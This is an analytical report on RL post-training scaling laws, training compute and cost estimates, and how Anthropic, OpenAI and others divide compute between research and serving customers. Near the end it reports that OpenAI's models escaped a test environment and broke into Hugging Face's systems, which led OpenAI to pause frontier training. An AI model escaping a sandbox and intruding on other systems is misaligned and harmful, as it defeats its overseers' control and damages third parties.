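Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model. They applied RL to seven versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their curve has a different shape. If L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong and C is the RL compute, then

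log L = −k × log C + E

where E sets the starting level and k measures how efficiently the model learns. With a k of 0.1, a value within the range that they plot, ten times more compute multiplies the errors by 0.79. A model that got half the problems wrong would then get about 40 per cent wrong. To halve its errors would take about 1,000 times more compute. This formula has no ceiling short of a perfect score, but progress along it is still very expensive.

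Larger models learned more efficiently, though k approached a limit and rose little beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. Reusing each problem up to 25 times did not make the results noticeably worse, which suggests that a shortage of new problems need not stop a run of this size.

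Both 2025 studies started from models that others had pretrained, so they could not show how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that testing this systematically at frontier scale would be prohibitively expensive, so they used chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles.

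With a small compute budget, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. A formula fitted to all the runs gave an RL share of about 20 per cent for the best 50-million-parameter model and 28 per cent for the best 680-million-parameter model. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

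In these experiments, RL complements pretraining rather than replacing it. If the pattern holds at the frontier, a developer that wants good returns from RL has to keep enlarging its pretraining runs, which are the hardest part of training to split between sites. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly found that the best model size grows predictably with the compute available for RL. However, chess is a narrow domain with clear rules, and the best share of compute for RL was still rising at the largest budgets tested.

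### What small runs cannot show about the frontier

The chess runs and the Qwen2.5 runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Even the study by Khatri and colleagues would cost only about $800,000 at $2 a GPU-hour. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 6,000 times that amount on research compute in 2024.

Short runs also cannot show where a curve will level off. Shen and colleagues found that most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in RL adds the same number of points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 for 200 steps and fitted both a line of this kind and the S-shaped curve. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued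 training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and programming flattened, so the line increasingly overestimated them.

Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute during the training of its 2026 model Muse Spark. On such a line, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, though a developer might still continue because the gains had not yet stopped. A developer can go further if the curve stays straight than if it flattens, but in both cases the compute needed for each step soon becomes very large.

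Academic researchers also test mainly on mathematics, often with problems drawn from the same collection as the training set, although customers pay for many other kinds of work. Tan and colleagues found only marginal gains when they tested their trained models on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematical training to Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, and on many other kinds of task one model improved where the other declined. Khatri and colleagues instead trained one model on mathematics and programming together, and its scores in both subjects followed predictable curves.

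A developer may therefore have to pay for RL in each field that it wants to sell to, and none of these experiments shows what that would cost. They also leave out tasks that take hours and require the model to use other software. Scoring such work can be expensive. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that rewarding a correct final answer takes little compute but the model learns slowly from it, while using a model to score each step of the reasoning requires additional inference.

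### What OpenAI's charts suggest

OpenAI has trained models with far more RL than any academic group, but it has published few measurements. When it announced o1 in 2024, it showed two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against compute per answer, but neither had numbers on its horizontal axis.

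In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord worked out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, which is half the slope. At that slope, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take two successive hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL. Ord found some support in a later chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26 to 88 per cent. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which OpenAI had trained with about ten times more RL. This is the ratio the half slope predicts.

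None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI may have changed other things between o1 and o3, and Ord inferred part of the pattern for GPT-5 by assuming another tenfold increase in RL. But the charts cover frontier models, unlike the academic studies.

The rule's effect on cost depends on how much RL a run already uses. The table applies Ord's exchange rate to a run with 100 units of pretraining and 1 unit of RL.

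| RL compute | Whole training run | Size relative to the first run | Extra inference giving the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times | about 3 times |
| 100 | 200 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 11 times | about 30 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 times | 100 times |

The first hundredfold increase in RL only doubles the size of the training run, because it brings RL level with pretraining. The second makes the run about a hundred times larger than it was at the start. Once the two are equal, ten times more RL makes the whole run 5.5 times larger, because 100 units each of pretraining and RL become 100 of pretraining and 1,000 of RL. Ord estimated that RL had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

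Ord also estimated what it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining. Earlier estimates put the equivalent at about 1,000 times more inference. His exchange rate squares that figure for RL, giving a millionfold increase. For a model trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each. Even a state could not pay for this. At Ord's rate, a government that outspent a company a hundredfold on RL would gain only as much capability as the company's customers could get from answers ten times as long.

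Companies may still have reason to buy RL, because they can spread its cost over their customers. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for RL and 100 to serve customers over the model's lifetime. If it raises RL to 14 units, at Ord's rate it can reach the same performance with about 27 units of serving, and its total compute falls from 101 units to 41. Beyond that point, more RL adds more compute than it saves. At this rate, Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and inference also puts about a third of the total into RL.

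### How firm the exchange rate is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that lengthening a model's answers is often a more efficient way to improve them than adding RL. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read from a few points on charts without numbers. It also argues that developers have probably found better methods since. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently when it was a tiny part of the cost of training, and much of the later work went into applying RL to new fields instead of improving further in mathematics.

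Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues, whose recipe improved more than twice as steeply with compute as the widely used method GRPO. If frontier developers achieved the same improvement over the slope in the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in RL would bring the same gain as a hundredfold increase in inference. The developer in the table would need a run of 200 units instead of 10,100 for the last gain, and the estimated increase in RL needed for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold. These estimates are not secure, because they change so much with one slope. However, the improvement over GRPO comes from a small model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which method produced the o1 chart or how much room it left for improvement.

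Ord also argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from inference. With answers of the same length, RL raised their scores modestly. It also enabled them to make good use of answers about 30 times longer, which raised their scores much more. He estimates that RL added about 1 per cent to the cost of training such a model, while the longer answers multiplied the cost of each use by 30.

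His division shows who pays for the gain, but not how much of it would have occurred without RL. A model that had not learned to reason could not have made good use of the extra tokens. Epoch AI adds that further RL enables models to complete some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference. But it agrees that customers then have to pay for the long answers those tasks require.

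Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the claim on different grounds. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the bill for a task can rise either because the task is larger or because the model uses more inference on a task of the same size. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If one model does an hour-long task for $3 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $30, the bill has risen tenfold but is still 3 per cent of what the person would charge. If the successor instead needs $30 to do the same one-hour task, or to do it slightly better, the developer has bought the improvement with inference. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing more than people.

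Redwood Research suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, but its charts used invented data to illustrate the idea. It gave a measurement in a separate post, using the time horizon defined by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Current frontier models do tasks of that length for roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, and that percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

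Since such a model fails half the time, a customer who tries again until it succeeds would pay about 6 per cent of a human wage on average, plus the cost of checking the work. The total would still be far below the wage, so developers could charge more as tasks become longer, as they must for longer answers to pay for themselves. If Redwood Research is right, costs per use are rising as Ord says, but customers have good reason to pay them.

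### Whether high inference costs last

Epoch AI argues that answers at a new level of ability soon become cheap, even where the first ones are expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

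Costs are falling because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reach an answer in fewer steps, write better software for running them and buy better chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that the fall may slow, because a model below some size is probably too small for complex work however well its developer trains it. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to do better on published tests than in use, so costs may be falling more slowly than measured.

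*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on three tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks). It combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used, and counted only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 observations the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

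Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two results are compatible. Suppose the best model costs $1 per question today. In a year, an answer of the same quality might cost 10 or 20 cents, while the best answer then available would cost between $3 and $18. Epoch AI's result applies to a customer satisfied with today's quality, while Ord's applies to one who always wants the newest model and therefore pays for the frontier.

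Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the progress came from spending more on each answer. When they compared models at the same price, about half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond disappeared, but much less did on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that the latter two tests benefited more from RL, which does not directly raise the cost of an answer. This weakens the claim that inference drove most of the gains, at least in mathematics and programming. However, their evidence is only a statistical association, and it depends on the sample. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for price did not change the measured rate of progress, but prices and scores both rose over time, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time.

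Developers' costs have also not necessarily fallen as fast as their prices. Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight models, whose prices should already be close to cost because any company can download and host them. On AIME, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but only 4.7-fold among the open ones. They attribute part of such differences to competition, which suggests that developers gave up some of their margin as prices fell. If so, lower prices leave less money for the next round of research unless customers buy much more.

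Gundlach and colleagues expect that whatever makes a frontier answer more expensive will probably make RL and testing more expensive too, because RL consists largely of running the model on tasks. They also warn that access to the best models may become limited to people and organisations with large budgets. Epoch AI similarly expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

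## Estimates of individual models: whether giant training runs have ended

Ord calculates that further RL becomes very expensive once a developer spends as much on it as on pretraining. Few developers say how close they are to that point, so outside researchers estimate the compute used to train closed models from technical reports, chip counts, launch presentations and press reports about budgets. These estimates are also the main evidence on whether the largest single runs, which the affordability argument is about, have stopped growing.

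### How outsiders price a training run

When a developer has published a model's design, a rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to predict the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI multiplied these three numbers and got about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

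The formula for the cost of a run converts FLOP into chip-hours and dollars. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, the chip DeepSeek used, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s at 25 per cent utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10 per cent utilisation, it takes 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million.

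RL usually runs at lower utilisation than pretraining because models generate text one token at a time. In pretraining, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. When a model writes out an attempted solution in RL, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, and its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting.

Nobody outside the companies knows how low utilisation goes. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix that describes their simulation. The geometric midpoints of the two RL ranges are about 10 per cent and about 3 per cent. The table shows what 10²⁵ FLOP would cost at each midpoint, using their assumed range of hourly prices.

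| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent (pretraining) | 11 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 10 per cent (RL, main text) | 28 million | $42 million | $56 million | $84 million |
| 3 per cent (RL, appendix) | 94 million | $140 million | $187 million | $281 million |

A FLOP of RL therefore costs about 2.5 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining on one assumption and about eight times as much on the other. The choice of assumption hardly affects the estimated cost of a model with very little RL, but it could more than double the estimate for a run that was half RL.

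An estimator also has to pair the utilisation with the right peak speed, because chips calculate faster at lower precision. Epoch AI worked out from DeepSeek's figures that V3's pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The utilisation was about 35 per cent measured against the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but only about 23 per cent measured against its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Combining the 23 per cent with the 16-bit speed would overstate the cost by half.

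For closed models, estimators often have to start from the hardware. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million to train. It started from what was known about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up from there, so any error in that assumption directly affects the cost estimate. The range is wider when less information is available. Denain and Wu's 90 per cent interval for the cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, runs from $5 million to $51 million.

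### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each full-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 broke this pattern. The exact numbers are uncertain, but GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

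Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for the training that followed. New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use more compute in the later stages. Epoch AI estimated that these methods allowed a developer to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would need only $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

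The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but applying them to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a better model still. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for the necessary experiments. RL takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model because the model has to attempt the tasks. OpenAI would also have needed more good tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubted that this was the deciding reason, since OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then a small one to imitate it.

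Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this. The reasoning about time pressure is plausible, but it depends on guesses about what OpenAI could have done. There is better evidence that OpenAI did not save money overall, even though the final run shrank. Epoch AI, relying on projections published by The Information, estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024.

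Other leading models besides GPT-5 also had modest final runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, took less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, a rate that compounds to more than fiftyfold. The software developer Willison (2025) posted a statement attributed to Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that later models would be much bigger. GPT-4's final run had cost a similar amount two years earlier.

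Other companies were still doing giant training runs, though some of these runs yielded little. Epoch AI noted that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if current trends continue.

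In 2024 and 2025, the best models no longer had to come from the largest training runs, but the largest runs kept growing. The cost of the largest run rose from about $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, or $80 million at cloud prices, to $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. This is growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, within the range that Cottier and colleagues had measured for earlier years.

Epoch AI expected the two to converge again. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would soon make up most of a training run, and developers could not expand their whole compute budget at that pace for much more than a year. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also adding chips much faster than it was enlarging its runs, which left it room for larger ones. Epoch AI said the forecast might fail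 if developers ran out of good pretraining data or of tasks suitable for RL.

### From o1 to o3, and when RL was due to catch up

The figure of tenfold growth every few months comes mainly from OpenAI's claim that training compute increased tenfold between o1 and o3. Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that OpenAI must have meant RL compute. The chart in OpenAI's presentation includes an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which scored about 25 per cent on AIME, a school mathematics competition. If that were the model's total compute, including pretraining, it could hardly have answered the questions.

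No one outside OpenAI knows how much RL the tenfold increase started from. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1, because their test scores were very similar, and estimated R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It also quoted Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to "hundreds of millions and billions". If RL had started near R1's level and grown tenfold every three to five months, it would have caught up with the largest runs by 2026. Epoch AI later put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under three tenfold increases above R1's RL stage, which would take about 9 to 15 months at that rate.

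DeepSeek's own cost figure suggests a lower starting point. *DeepSeek releases R1 model trained for $294,000 on 512 H800 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the cost that DeepSeek gave in a *Nature* paper. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. If DeepSeek priced its chips at $2 an hour, $294,000 paid for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. Even running nonstop at their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could not have performed 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. At 10 per cent utilisation, they would have performed about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of the estimate. Starting there adds one more tenfold step, which delays the forecast date by three to five months.

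xAI reached the point where RL matched pretraining sooner than that. At the launch of Grok 4, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, noted, xAI said that it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) described the compute for RL and pretraining as equal, a first in the industry. If the two pretraining runs were about the same size, RL went from about a tenth of pretraining to all of it, and the whole run grew by only about 80 per cent.

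"Equal compute" is ambiguous, though, because RL gets fewer FLOP per chip-hour. If xAI meant equal FLOP, then at utilisations of 25 per cent for pretraining and 10 per cent for RL, the RL stage took about 70 per cent of the chip-hours, or about $350 million of the $490 million. If it meant equal chip-hours, each stage cost about $245 million, and RL accounted for less than a third of the FLOP. Either way, xAI had already spent the hundreds of millions on RL that Amodei had predicted six months earlier.

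OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the same ratio for their current models, so whether they reached parity by 2026 can only be inferred.

### RL shares in published models

Developers that publish their methods have mostly reported small RL stages.

| Model | RL stage | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01 per cent | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's training details |
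| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1 per cent | Nvidia's chip-hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | about 6 per cent | DeepSeek's figure, against $5.3 million for V3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | about 100 per cent | xAI's claim at launch |

The RL shares for Microsoft and Nvidia leave out the help they got from other developers' models. Before the RL stage, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained its model on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. Both models had therefore learned much of their reasoning by imitation, and OpenAI and DeepSeek had paid for the RL behind it. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. Because models can learn this way, a good test score does not show how much RL a model has had. Nvidia's model, for example, did about as well as o1 and R1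 on published tests.

The same difficulty affects the definition of a training run. Epoch AI pointed out that when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. GPT-5 may look small partly because of how estimators count this compute.

The table also mixes leading laboratories with companies adapting existing models. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, wrote in 2025 that laboratories were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. xAI seems to have been an exception with Grok 4. That model improved only modestly, so a competitor might have concluded that it should improve its methods before spending as much on RL.

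### Large runs in 2026

In the April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman about the argument that developers no longer needed bigger training runs because a good enough model could improve in other ways. Brockman replied that the gains from each step of making a model multiply one another. He said a better pretrained model learns faster during RL and makes fewer mistakes while practising, so improving pretraining makes all the later steps easier. He described Spud, a model then in development, as a new pretrained base drawing on about two years of research.

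His account agrees with the chess experiments, in which models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. He also had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI was spending heavily on data centres for such runs. But he said the expense of running the base model limits how large it can be, because RL runs it so often. He said OpenAI used to concentrate on the raw ability that pretraining gave a model, and had since learned to weigh that against the expense of running it.

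OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5 therefore appears to have been right, unless OpenAI was measuring the run's size by something other than FLOP. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first training run on that many chips, but declined to discuss Astra's internal details when asked whether it was a new pretrained model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, RL and alignment together and gives no compute figure for any of them.

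As of October 2026, no outside estimate with a published method appears to exist for the training compute of Astra or any other closed model released this year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers have, but not how much they used to train each model.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, running for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation, could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the total for Grok 4. Under the same assumptions, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the total for Grok 4. That smaller run would use 240 million chip-hours and cost roughly $720 million at $3 an hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu use for the older H800.

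OpenAI has not said how long Astra's training took or whether it used all the chips throughout, and a run half as long would cost half as much. If RL made up a large share of the training, utilisation and therefore total FLOP would be lower, but the chip-hours would cost the same. OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and it isn't clear whether the "largest run" includes the compute for those models. Subject to these uncertainties, $720 million is close to the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues had projected for the largest run of 2027, and less than a tenth of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2025.

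RL runs now seem to be very large. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, then resumed at a smaller scale. In August it said that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that the company had held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. The company restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones.

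OpenAI did not give the size of the run, so its statements cannot show whether RL now uses more compute than pretraining there. They do show that the company plans individual RL runs large enough to announce, and that it planned them for later versions of a model it was about to sell. This fits the staged spending that o1 and o3 suggested, and it means that a move towards RL does not by itself end giant runs. OpenAI attributed the delay to security and did not mention a shortage of money.

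The next increase in hardware may be larger. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, there are already plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever follows Astra. A single 100-day run using all of them would cost about $2.9 billion at $3 per chip-hour. But OpenAI could also divide the chips among several RL runs, experiments and customers.

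## Company accounts: how compute divides between research, training and customers

Developers rarely say how they divide their chips among training runs, experiments and customers. Until the end of 2025, outsiders relied mostly on figures that journalists had seen in investor documents. Since then, three developers have published accounts in order to sell shares to the public: the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in Hong Kong, and Anthropic in the United States.

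### Anthropic's prospectus

The fullest figures for a frontier developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 in order to offer shares. The commission does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and Anthropic warned in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, that its information was still incomplete and might change. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are also unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than any leak.

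Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). It also reported a $2.38 billion cost of revenue, mainly for running its Claude models for paying customers, but did not say how the rest of the compute was divided. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the R&D share by subtracting from the total the whole cost of revenue, which it treated as serving compute, and an upper estimate for free users.

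| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, with infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

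Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Including free users raises these limits to 49 and 34 per cent. The bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and on these estimates about 71 per cent of the increase went to training, research and internal use.

Most of the new compute went to research, the opposite of Ord's first scenario, in which most of it goes into answering customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, so a lack of sales does not explain why serving shrank.

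Part of the reason is a shortage of chips. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available, and Tom's Hardware infers that this held down the cost of serving. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, assigns them wherever they are most productive. It could therefore have sold more answers by taking chips away from research. Instead it kept at least two thirds of its compute for research and internal use, which suggests that it expected more from its next models than from additional sales of the current ones. If it ran short of money, it could move some of those chips to customers, though this would slow its research.

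The pool makes the division less certain, because Anthropic has not disclosed how it splits the cost of shared chips between uses. That method has mattered more since the summer, when costs rose. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Around $5 billion of the third-quarter total paid for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity of its own, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

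If short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, the same capacity at long-term prices would have cost about $7.4 billion, so a quarter of the bill would reflect higher prices. If customers also used 30 per cent of the capacity, and Anthropic allocated costs at the average price, serving would make up 30 per cent of the cost. But Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand outruns its long-term supply, so it could reasonably allocate the higher price to customer use. Serving would then, with the chips doing the same work, make up 45 per cent of the cost.

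### What reporters and investors have seen

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending was only 7 per cent below the figure reported from the company's prospectus, though Epoch AI had called the estimate somewhat speculative. It was based on reports in The Information, a technology news site, which gave $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI took the training figure to mean all research compute, and the margin implies $2.7 billion for inference, making a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus puts the total at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Inference made up 40 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate, which is below the limit of 44 per cent that Tom's Hardware calculated for the first half of that year.

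OpenAI has not filed public accounts. Its figures for 2024 come from documents it gave investors in September of that year, so they include projections for the final quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread its research bill over two years, which means it spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on training and research together. If OpenAI spread the bill over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

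The $1.8 billion understates how much inference the world ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft also ran them for its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's figure leaves out this cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive only about 20 per cent of the revenue from those products, and under terms renegotiated in April 2026 it now receives none. A developer that licenses its models can therefore report a high research share partly because another company pays to serve them.

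Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, or a little over $8 billion for each use, close to the $9 billion of research compute that OpenAI had projected. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show total costs of $34 billion, of which close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That is also about $17 billion, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI bought compute from others too and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

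The table lists the available divisions, with the filed accounts first. It counts free users under serving.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66 per cent | prospectus, with estimates by Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79 per cent | stock exchange documents |
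| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95 per cent | stock exchange documents |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 per cent | press reports |
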